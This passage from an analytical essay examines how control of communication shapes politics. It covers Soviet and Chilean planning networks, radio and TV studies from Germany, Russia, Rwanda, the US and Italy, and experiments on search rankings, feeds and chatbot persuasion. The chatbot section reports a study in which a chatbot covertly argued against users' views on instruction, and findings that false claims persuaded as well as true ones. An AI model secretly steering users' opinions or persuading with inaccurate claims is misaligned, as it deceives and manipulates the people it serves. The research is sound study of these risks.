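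These explanations are compatible with the one about rivalry, which helps explain why the government never approved the full plan. Bad data and scarce computers suggest that the plan would have worked badly anyway. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a month but reports a capacity of 100, because a higher figure would bring a higher target. Glushkov's models might have detected the lie by comparing the report with the factory's steel and electricity use, but other managers had similar reasons to falsify those figures.

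The Soviet case therefore suggests that more than a lack of computing power kept a dictatorship from running everything from the center. The one-party state already concentrated a great deal of power, but its officials competed with one another and controlled the information the center needed. Their resistance did not give ordinary citizens more influence.

### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, and his socialist government nationalized many companies that it then had to manage. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the government, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) tells the history of the project that followed. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how Beer and a Chilean team designed models of the nationalized factories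 and a network to carry economic data quickly between the factories and the government.

The network used telex machines, which are typewriters that send messages to one another over wires. Factories would report a few daily figures, such as output and absenteeism, to a computer in Santiago, where a program would compare each figure with its usual range. If a figure was outside that range, the program would alert the factory first, and would alert the next level of management only if the factory did not correct the problem within a set time. Officials would discuss larger problems in an operations room with screens on the walls. Under OGAS, by contrast, the center would have received a regular flow of information about the whole economy.

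In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government, and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials began using the telex network to find out which roads were open, where goods were running short and which trucks were available. People typed and read the messages themselves, so the computer played little part.

The network helped the government keep some supplies moving, but it did not end the strike. The strike ended in November, after Allende brought military commanders into his cabinet. The network also gave the government no control over what the public read, and the country's leading newspaper, *El Mercurio*, remained firmly opposed to Allende. The telex machines increased the government's power by helping officials coordinate with one another, not by helping them persuade the public.

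Writers still disagree about what the finished system would have done. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) says its purpose was to let "powerful men" make decisions about production, labor and transport in real time. Radical Philosophy's *Transitional programme* presents it as an attempt at democratic socialist planning. According to Hughes, Beer saw cybernetics as a way to replace bureaucracy with feedback that needed no hierarchy. Fifth Estate's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, a left-wing review of Medina's book, says the government had to pay "lip service" to worker participation, and argues that the design allowed people freedom only as long as the state could easily neutralize whatever they did.

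Much of this disagreement is about who could change the rules. A factory with a week to solve its own problem has real independence, but if the ministry can shorten the week to an hour, it can use the same machines to supervise the factory closely. Workers would have needed a say in the deadlines and in which figures the factory reported, not just a seat in the operations room. Beer's intentions can't settle the question, because later officials might not have shared them.

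Chile's experience can't settle the question either. Medina notes that Chile never completely implemented the system, and a military coup on September 11, 1973, ended both the government and the project. The new dictatorship ruled for almost 17 years without Cybersyn, which might suggest that the system was not very useful for controlling people, but the dictatorship also sold many of the companies Cybersyn had been designed to manage.

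### Rival officials and simple networks

The Soviet and American cases suggest that people who lose power to a communication system can resist it if its owner needs something from them that is hard to get elsewhere. Soviet ministries could obstruct OGAS because it needed information that only they and their factories could supply. Western Union's telegraph operators, by contrast, were employees, and its customers had to hand over their messages in order to send them. The broader claim that officials will block any system that threatens their own power fits OGAS but not the other two cases. In Chile, a government official invited Beer, and the project's enemies were outside the government. In the United States, some elected officials wanted to weaken a private monopoly and could not.

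The strike in Chile and the rise of Western Union and the AP show that a simple network can be enough to give its controller an advantage. The American companies gained their position with wires, clerks and contracts, and Chile had a working network during the strike but never finished the computer part of Cybersyn. These cases don't show how much a computer would have added, because neither Chile nor the companies had a complete computer system to compare with the network.

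The Soviet ministries ran computers for years without a common network or reliable data, and produced mostly paperwork. A modern platform has fewer of these problems because it records its users' activity directly instead of relying on figures from ministries.

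## Natural experiments with radio and television

People rather than machines chose what to broadcast on the radio and television channels that economists have studied most closely. Evidence from these channels can therefore show whether control of a channel changes political outcomes, but not whether automation makes that control cheaper or harder to take away.

### How hills and delays replace random assignment

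Comparing a channel's audience with everyone else is misleading, because people choose channels they already agree with. Researchers therefore look for places where some people received a channel and others did not, for reasons unrelated to politics.

Where hills block a radio signal, researchers can compare villages with better and worse reception. They adjust statistically for distance from the transmitter, altitude and district, then compare villages whose reception still differs because of the hills in between. Distance alone would be a poor basis for comparison because a station's owners may put the transmitter near their supporters. A staggered rollout allows a similar comparison. If one town gets a channel in 1983 and another does not get it until 1987, the second shows roughly what would have happened in the first without the channel, provided the company did not choose the early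 towns for a reason connected with their later votes.

Researchers using this method should check that the two groups are similar in other respects and that a different station with different programs does not produce the same effect. They should also check that people who could receive the signal listened to it. Danning (2018) notes in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that most researchers measure where a signal was available, then use surveys or subscription records to confirm that more people there tuned in.

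### A change of government and an independent channel

In Germany, radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed when the government controlling it changed. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with better and worse access to radio. After the democratic Weimar government introduced pro-government political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with better access. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and radio stations then campaigned for the Nazis. In the election of 5 March, the last one with competing parties, the Nazis gained more votes in areas with better access.

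Only about five weeks separated the two dates, so the listeners and transmitters can hardly have changed much. The arrests and street violence of those weeks probably don't explain the reversal either, unless they were worse where radio reception was good. The most likely explanation is that radio's effect depended on who chose the programs.

At the time of Russia's December 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares election results in areas with different access to NTV. It estimates that the channel reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

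These are large effects. The government party, Unity, was only a few months old, and many voters had not settled on it. In a survey that Enikolopov and colleagues used, 11% of respondents who stated an intention planned to vote for Unity, but 28% of those who later reported a vote said they had chosen it. The two groups were not identical, so the figures only roughly indicate how many people changed their minds. The survey also helps with the problem of self-selection. Among people with the same voting intentions a month before the election, Enikolopov and colleagues found that those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition.

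NTV weakened the people in power, which is evidence that an independent channel can disperse influence as well as concentrate it. This check on their power ended in 2001, when the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority set up the radio station RTLM in 1993. After President Juvénal Habyarimana died in an attack on his plane in April 1994, the extremists' allies seized the government, and the station called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Listeners also learned from its broadcasts that the government would not punish killers and that Hutus who refused to take part risked being treated as enemies. At least 500,000 Tutsis had died by late July.

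In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used the way Rwanda's hills blocked radio signals to estimate how many people took part in the genocide because of broadcasts by the radio station RTLM. The station had two transmitters, one on a mountain in the northwest and one in the capital. He calculated which parts of 1,065 villages their signals reached, and compared villages within the same commune, a local district. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted: about 77,000 for organized violence, mostly as militia members, and about 432,000 for less organized attacks.

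A typical difference in coverage between villages (one standard deviation, or 23% of a village's area) was associated with 12 to 13% more people prosecuted. Full coverage would mean 62 to 69% more than no coverage, but Danning notes that only 104 villages had a signal over even half their area. Radio Rwanda, the government's less extreme station, had no detectable effect, which suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered, not just access to radio.

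Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. About 22,000 of them belonged to militias, and his estimates imply that 16,000 of those took part because of broadcasts in neighboring villages. He found no such effect from villages more than 10 kilometers away. Militia members probably heard the radio and then recruited people nearby in person, so the station influenced people who may never have listened to it.

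Other researchers have given the station a smaller role. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), Scott Straus rejected the common view that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide. He interviewed 210 perpetrators, most of whom said that local people had mobilized them. According to Danning, Straus also observed that the most extreme broadcasts aired after most of the killing.

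Danning himself doubts that reception measures listening in this case, because no survey of Rwandan listeners exists. About 34% of households owned a radio, but the signal covered the homes of only about 20% of the population. Rwandans may also have listened away from home, since people in nearby countries carried portable radios to the fields and many Rwandan fields were on slopes where reception was better. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop and then told his neighbors what he had heard.

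This kind of listening would make villages with good and bad reception more alike, so by itself it would probably lead Yanagizawa-Drott to underestimate the station's effect. Danning raises the more damaging possibility that families in some kinds of terrain were more likely to live in valley bottoms. If so, the signal map could be systematically wrong, and the error could go in either direction.

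Two further tests found no effect. Danning removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's model, and the model predicted prosecutions just as well in villages that had not been used to fit it. He also cites an analysis by Hollie Nyseth Brehm that compared whole communes and found no significant link between coverage and killing. Her result contradicts Yanagizawa-Drott's less than it seems to, because Yanagizawa-Drott relied on differences between villages within a commune, which a comparison of whole communes leaves out. Danning's test is harder to dismiss, but radio could have influenced a tenth of participants and still added little to the prediction, because villages differ in so many other ways.

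Danning accepts that a 10% estimate is modest and doesn't necessarily conflict with the interviews. The station plausibly recruited tens of thousands of people, but the exact number is uncertain.

### Fox News and the order of channels

American cable companies put the same channel at different numbers in different towns. People flipping through channels are more likely to stop at one near the start of the list. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used these differences to measure the influence of the conservative channel Fox News.

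Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news* describes checks on whether cable companies had put Fox News nearer the front of the channel list where people already liked it. Fox News did not have systematically better positions in places that had been more conservative before it arrived. Its cable position also did not predict how much satellite subscribers in the same zip code watched it. Those subscribers had a different channel list, so if cable companies had followed local tastes, satellite subscribers should also have watched more Fox News where its cable position was better.

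The Republican candidate John McCain got 0.27 percentage points more of the vote in 2008 for every ten places earlier that Fox News appeared in the cable channel lineup. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that Republicans gained 0.3 points among viewers whom the earlier position led to watch 2.5 more minutes a week.

They then used a model of viewers and voters to estimate how people would have voted without Fox News. According to The Emory Wheel, a student newspaper, the channel added 0.46 points to the Republican vote in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. These estimates are less certain than the effect of channel position, because no comparable group of American towns lost Fox News during those elections. The estimate for 2000 also varies between accounts. Ali Yurukoglu of Stanford Graduate School of Business says Republicans would have lost 1 to 2% of the vote in the average county if the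 channel had disappeared.

Even a 0.46-point shift would have been enough to decide the 2000 presidential election, which George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes. With a margin that small, other minor factors, such as a rainstorm in the right county, would also have been enough. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that "anything could flip an election" when the race is close.

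### An entertainment channel and its owner's later career

Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, reached different parts of Italy at different times in the early 1980s. Until 1985 it carried only light entertainment. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that early access to the network raised support for Berlusconi's party in his first campaign, in 1994. The difference between municipalities with and without early access, which an earlier version of the paper put at one to two percentage points, lasted for five elections.

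The effect came mainly from the very young and the elderly, who watched the most television. Durante and colleagues found that people who had watched entertainment television as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and they argue that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. Childhood viewing cannot explain the effect on elderly viewers, who were already adults when Mediaset arrived. They may have become loyal to Berlusconi's channels, which later also carried news.

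If the argument about children is right, the programs changed politics without containing a political message. Someone looking for propaganda in 1983 would not have found it in a game show. Berlusconi probably did not plan the political gain, since he entered politics about a decade later. The effect lasted for five elections, which is long for a media effect, but he still lost the elections of 1996 and 2006.

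### Whether owners impose their views

An owner with the power to change votes may never use it, and a slanted channel may just be giving its audience what it wants. Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain (2019) tested these possibilities with local television news in the United States, where the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought 14 stations in 2017. They examined the coverage of 743 stations over nine months of that year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant*.

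Martin and McCrain compared the stations that Sinclair bought with other stations in the same markets. If local viewers had become more conservative or lost interest in local politics, the competing stations should have changed too. Compared with those competitors, the Sinclair stations increased their coverage of national politics by about three percentage points, about a quarter of the usual level, mostly in place of local politics. Their language also moved to the right by about one standard deviation across stations. The new programs lost a few viewers, so audience demand is a poor explanation for the change.

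This is good evidence that owners change the news, but Martin and McCrain did not measure votes. Sinclair's behavior also does not generalize to all large companies, because other groups changed local coverage in different directions when they bought stations.

In 2018 Sinclair ordered its anchors across the country to read an identical script about "fake news". Unlike a change to a feed's ranking weights, this required many people to cooperate on camera, and anyone could compare the recordings.

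### What a secret police chief paid

Vladimiro Montesinos, the Peruvian secret police chief whose records of bribes Besley and Prat cited, worked for President Alberto Fujimori and made the people he paid sign contracts. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare prices:

- Judges received 1.5 to 4 times their official salaries.
- Politicians received several times their official incomes.
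- A television channel's owner received about 100 times as much as a judge or a politician. One channel's bribe was five times the total for all the opposition politicians.

One television contract gave Montesinos direct editorial control over the daily news, according to Infospigot's *Monetizing Democracy*. Montesinos was willing to pay more to disable the news media than any other check on the government, and McMillan and Zoido conclude from this that the media were the strongest check.

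The high price shows only that Montesinos thought control of a channel was worth at least that much. A judge who took a smaller bribe might have been worth just as much to him. McMillan and Zoido acknowledge that a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed a wealthy television owner. The price also depends on the number of possible sellers. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party had 52 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed nine more for a majority. Montesinos could look for the nine cheapest among the 68 other members, so none of them could ask for much. He could not replace one television channel with another, because a single channel outside his control could expose him. Besley and Prat's model of media capture makes the same prediction.

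Montesinos had spent millions on the larger channels, but this did not protect him in September 2000, when Canal N, a small cable news channel outside his control, broadcast a video of him paying an opposition congressman. Fujimori announced new elections two days later and was out of office by the end of November.

Wiener ranked control of communication above the other forces that stop a society from correcting itself. The bribes Montesinos recorded in Peru give Wiener's claim only limited support, because they allow communication to be compared with courts and politicians, not with the things Wiener had in mind, such as wealth and privacy. The records also give no price for the army, which would have been the more obvious alternative for a government that had lost control of the news.

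### Why the effects differ

These estimates cannot be ranked by size because they measure the effects of different changes. The 0.3-point effect comes from watching a few more minutes of Fox News, while the 8.9-point effect in Russia comes from having access to a whole channel.

NTV had less effect on Russians who knew more about politics or used other sources of political news, and more effect on retired people, who watched more television. This fits Prat's attention shares, in which a source has the most power over voters who use no other source. It also suggests why NTV, as the only independent national channel, could matter so much when the government controlled the others.

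Existing beliefs can even make propaganda backfire. Danning reports that Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews and antisemitic letters to a newspaper in places where antisemitism had historically been high, but reduced them where it had been low. He also cites research finding that extreme nationalist parties got more support in Croatian villages that could receive Serbian radio, an effect the Serbian broadcasters presumably did not intend.

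A broadcaster's influence also depends on whether the government backs it. RTLM could tell listeners that they would go unpunished, and they had reason to believe it because the prime minister spoke on air. An opposition station could not have made that promise. A foreign channel can also fail to move people against a government that might punish them. Danning cites a comparison of East German areas with and without West German television that found no link between reception and protests.

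### From broadcasts to automated selection

Of these results, the Fox News one is the closest to the effect of a ranking system. When a cable company moved the channel up the list, the programs stayed the same, but viewers watched more of the channel and some voted differently. This is evidence that selecting content can influence politics separately from generating it. A feed also orders content, but it does so for each user and can reorder it every few minutes, while a channel number may stay the same for years.

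Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a possible loop in cable news, in which slanted programs move viewers' opinions and the viewers then want more slant. Cable viewers still have to change the channel themselves, but ranking software could learn from what they watch and show them more of it. However, Yurukoglu called the polarization that the model predicts among the public fairly modest, and much smaller than the polarization in Congress.

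Automated selection could also avoid the backlash that Nazi radio produced in some places. In a hypothetical case, a message moves half the public 4 points toward the sender and the other half 3 points away. Broadcasting it to everyone gains half a point on average, while sending it only to the receptive half gains 2 points, four times as much. This advantage depends on the software identifying receptive people and on the message not spreading beyond them. In Rwanda, messages did spread to neighboring villages by means other than radio.

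Personalized feeds may be worse than radio at getting people to act together, because someone who sees a call to violence in their feed can't tell whether the neighbors have seen it too. In Rwanda, militia violence hardly rose with radio coverage where coverage was low, but it rose sharply once the signal reached a large part of a village. Yanagizawa-Drott cautions that these estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with people encouraging one another when many hear the same broadcast.

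RTLM needed only two transmitters and a small staff, not automation, to broadcast one message to much of Rwanda. Automation makes a bigger difference in choosing among millions of messages for millions of people, which no radio station ever had enough staff to do.

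## Controlled experiments with rankings, feeds and chatbots

In a controlled experiment, terrain and local tastes don't distort the results the way they can in studies of radio and television. Researchers still have to decide what to change, for how long, and what to measure, and different decisions have produced results that seem to contradict one another.

### Biased search results

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments on search engines in an article that Epstein (2023) later reprinted in testimony to a US Senate committee. For each of the first three, they recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election. Hardly any participants had heard of either candidate. They read short biographies, said how they would vote, and then spent up to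 15 minutes with a mock search engine that offered everyone the same 30 real web pages. A third of the participants saw the pages favorable to Gillard first, a third saw those favorable to Abbott first, and the rest saw a neutral order.

Of the 68 people in the first experiment, the number who preferred the candidate their search results favored rose from 31 to 46. Epstein and Robertson call this a 48% increase because they divide the 15 new supporters by the original 31. When they repeated the test online with 2,100 Americans, the increase was 37%.

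The effect was much smaller in a real campaign. During India's 2014 national election, the researchers recruited 2,150 undecided voters and gave each of them search results that favored one of the three main candidates. The number of voters who supported the candidate favored in their results rose from 728 to 805, an increase of 10.6%, or 3.6 percentage points as a share of all participants. These voters already knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a campaign, while the people in San Diego had little information besides the search results.

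Epstein and Robertson nevertheless summarize their findings as shifts of "20% or more". For India, they got 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had reacted against the rankings. Removing 56 people from the original 728 supporters produces exactly this shift, so they seem to be the supporters the favored candidates lost. Leaving out such people afterward would make any manipulation look stronger. A search company could get the same result only if it knew in advance who would react this way.

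They also estimated how large a lead a search company could overturn in a two-candidate election:

lead = *i* × *u* × *m*

Here *i* is the share of voters who are online, *u* is the share of those voters who are undecided, and *m* is the percentage increase in support. Suppose 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, or 8% of the electorate. If the undecided voters are evenly split between two candidates, each has the support of 4% of the electorate from this group. A 25% increase for one candidate then moves 1% of the electorate from the other, which closes a gap of 2 points. With the 10.6% increase from India, the shift closes a gap of only about 0.8 points.

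Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* objects that this formula assumes the same effect on every undecided voter. It adds that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates. The formula also assumes the effect lasts until election day. Epstein and Robertson admit the effect might be brief, but they speculate that hundreds of biased searches would make it stronger and more stable.

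In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same mock search engine with 1,137 Americans who had no strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. The number of people who held the view favored by the search results rose by 25% for artificial intelligence, 31% for fracking and 18% for the origins of homosexuality. This shows that the effect isn't limited to opinions about candidates, but the study comes from the same institute and has the same artificial setting.

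In an independent test, *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave 364 people with mild opinions a page of ten results on a topic such as zoos or bottled water. Five results supported each side, and only their order varied. The order had no detectable effect on how much people changed their minds. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments, by contrast, the first page was almost entirely one-sided, and participants spent most of their time there. The biased rankings may therefore have shifted opinions because people read mostly one side, not because they gave extra weight to whatever they read first.

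In their main analysis, Draws and colleagues measured how much each opinion changed but not in which direction, so they could have missed a ranking that pushed people toward the favored side without making the changes any larger. But *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports a result consistent with theirs. A biased list of results predicted changes of opinion only when participants clicked through to the articles.

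If a ranking has to be one-sided to work, a search company is still nearly as powerful, because it determines what is on the first page and most users never look past it. But the manipulation is easier to catch, because an outsider can count the first-page results that favor each side. Epstein and Robertson reply that a company could show biased rankings only to susceptible voters, and an auditor using another account would never see them.

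### Early experiments on Facebook and Twitter

Experiments on real platforms can show what people do on a service they already use, which a mock search engine can't. The first very large political experiment of this kind took place on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, when Facebook showed users a message encouraging them to vote. Robert Bond and colleagues published the results in 2012. According to Epstein and Robertson's summary, the message went to 61 million users and led more than 340,000 additional people to vote.

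That is roughly one extra voter for every 180 users, but these were actual votes, and the researchers checked a sample of users against public voting records. Much of the effect came through friends of the people who saw the message. Facebook encouraged everyone to vote, so the experiment didn't favor a party. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that the company could have shown the message only to one party's likely supporters. The message would still have been neither false nor partisan, so users would have had little reason to complain.

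Twitter ran a much longer experiment. When it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of nearly two million accounts on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, some of whom worked at Twitter, used this group to measure how ranking affected the visibility of politicians' posts. Their 2022 article reports that ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. They did not measure whether ranking changed users' beliefs, and they could not explain why the right gained more.

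Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also let outside academics test whether its feeds change users' beliefs. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved thousands of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. When the results appeared in 2023, many readers took them as evidence that ranking has little political effect.

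In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that the comparison could mislead readers into thinking that Facebook's usual ranking reduces misinformation. After the election, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking system to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the users who stayed on the ranked feed saw less misinformation than they would have in normal times.

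Their criticism applies mostly to what users saw. It means that nobody tested the normal ranking for the whole three months, but it doesn't show that attitudes would have changed under that ranking. It also shows a drawback of working with a platform. Meta's cooperation gave the researchers a very large sample, but the company could still change the software during the experiment.

### Turning the ranking on and off

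Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, avoided this dependence because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed in 2023. That summer, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay with it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished the study. About three-quarters had used the ranked feed beforehand and a quarter the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

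Turning off the ranked feed had no measurable effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but turning it on moved opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

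On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so it can be used to compare surveys with different questions. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

The ranked feed contained more conservative posts (17% of the total, compared with 15% in the chronological feed) and far fewer posts from news organizations (11%, compared with 27%). Gauthier and colleagues think the lasting effect came from the accounts people chose to follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed began following more accounts run by conservative activists. Even in chronological order, their feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the ranking off still follow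 those accounts, so they keep seeing much of the content it led them to.

If this explanation is right, the Meta study could not have detected the most important effect, because its participants had been using a ranked feed for years. However, the result for turning the ranking on comes from only 1,206 people, all of whom had deliberately avoided X's default setting and who were older and better educated than the other users. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could make these people react differently.

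The experiment did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the parties. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change in opinions, and Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The ranking seems to have strengthened opinions that people were already inclined to hold.

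A different experiment on X did change feelings about the parties. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day study of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or contempt for democracy, then moved those posts up the feed for some people and down for others.

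People who saw less of this material became about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale from cold to warm, and people who saw more became about 2 points cooler, according to Northeastern Global News. The researchers reordered the feeds without removing anything, and one of them, Chenyan Jia, said users could not notice the new order.

The two results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved the posts most likely to affect how people feel about the other party, while X's own ranking moved many kinds of posts at once. An owner who wanted a particular effect could use Piccardi and colleagues' method on every user. This would require modest resources, since a small academic team ran the experiment without the company's help.

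### Chatbots that argue openly

A ranking system can only work with existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new argument for each person and answer objections. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes an experiment in which Americans talked to a chatbot in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, about four times the effect of video advertisements in the previous two elections. A chatbot that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him.

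*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive chatbots and skilled people are. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first experiment, these conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants discussed something unrelated to politics.

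| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

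The chatbots were more persuasive than the debaters largely because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders had told them false things.

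Besley and Prat's model of media capture does not include false claims like these. The chatbots in this study made an average of 37 claims per conversation, which leaves little time to check any of them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence. The AI's advantage therefore extended to persuading people to give away real money, although the sums were tiny and participants had only just received them.

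The effects on opinion had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which such persuasion could concentrate influence. The best systems might go mainly to those who already have the most money. But even if every campaign could use the same systems, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for. A political campaign can replace a human persuader who refuses to argue for something. If three companies made all the good models and all three excluded a position, its supporters could not use any of those models to argue for it, though an open-weight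 model, which anyone can download and run, would give them another option.

Cheap persuasion could also help small groups. A charity that can't afford canvassers could use a chatbot to compete with a rival that can. The experiments support both possibilities equally because they measure how persuasive the systems are, not who would get to use them.

### A chatbot that argued in secret

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic, but a company that wanted to influence its users would first have to get them to discuss it. To test how well this works, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They recruited registered voters in three American states, gave them four weeks to get used to the service, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

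For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about the policy.

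The secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to the 51st and 64th percentiles, respectively. Velez and colleagues calculated that in an imaginary vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. For the secret persuasion, the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point shift in the wrong direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended direction.

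The main obstacle was that conversations offered few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the secret group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60% by the end. People rarely discuss such topics with a chatbot. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

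The rarity of the secret arguments does not fully explain the result, however. Participants whose earlier conversations had the most openings got more than twice as many secret arguments as those whose conversations had the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a passing remark will have little effect.

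People in the secret group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. They did not use it any less during the study, but the researchers were paying everyone to have ten conversations a week, and real customers would be free to leave.

A determined company could probably produce larger effects. Velez and colleagues only changed the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to be more persuasive and concentrate on users who bring up politics themselves. But the researchers picked a policy on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect even smaller effects on more divisive subjects.

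### Assistants that suggest what to write

People also use language models to write their own messages, so a company can influence opinion through the text its model suggests, without making an argument. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set to favor one side. Independent judges found that their posts leaned toward the assistant's side, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward leaned the same way.

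The survey came immediately after the writing, so the experiment doesn't show that the change lasted. But the posts would have stayed online, and a reader who distrusts chatbots might trust a friend's post without knowing that software had suggested half of it. The slant could then reach people who never use the assistant, much as RTLM's broadcasts reached Rwandans through their neighbors.

A writing assistant also has many more opportunities to influence users than the chatbot with secret instructions. It doesn't have to bring up politics, because the user has already decided to write about it. A biased suggestion might therefore be harder to notice than an unprompted argument, though nobody has compared the two in the same experiment.

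### Why the results differ

The timing of the measurements explains part of the difference between 1 point and 21. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but many of the secret arguments were weeks old by the end of the study. If the 21 points faded in the same proportion as the AI's effect did in the British experiments, from 12.9 to 1.9, about 3 points would remain. This extrapolates from one study to another, and the secret effect would presumably fade too, but it suggests that the lasting difference is much smaller than twentyfold.

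Velez and colleagues' data also suggest that recent arguments have more effect. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income in the last 24 hours, the secret persuasion had about three times its average effect. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over the eight weeks. This is evidence against Epstein and Robertson's guess that repetition would make such influence stronger, at least for brief remarks by a chatbot.

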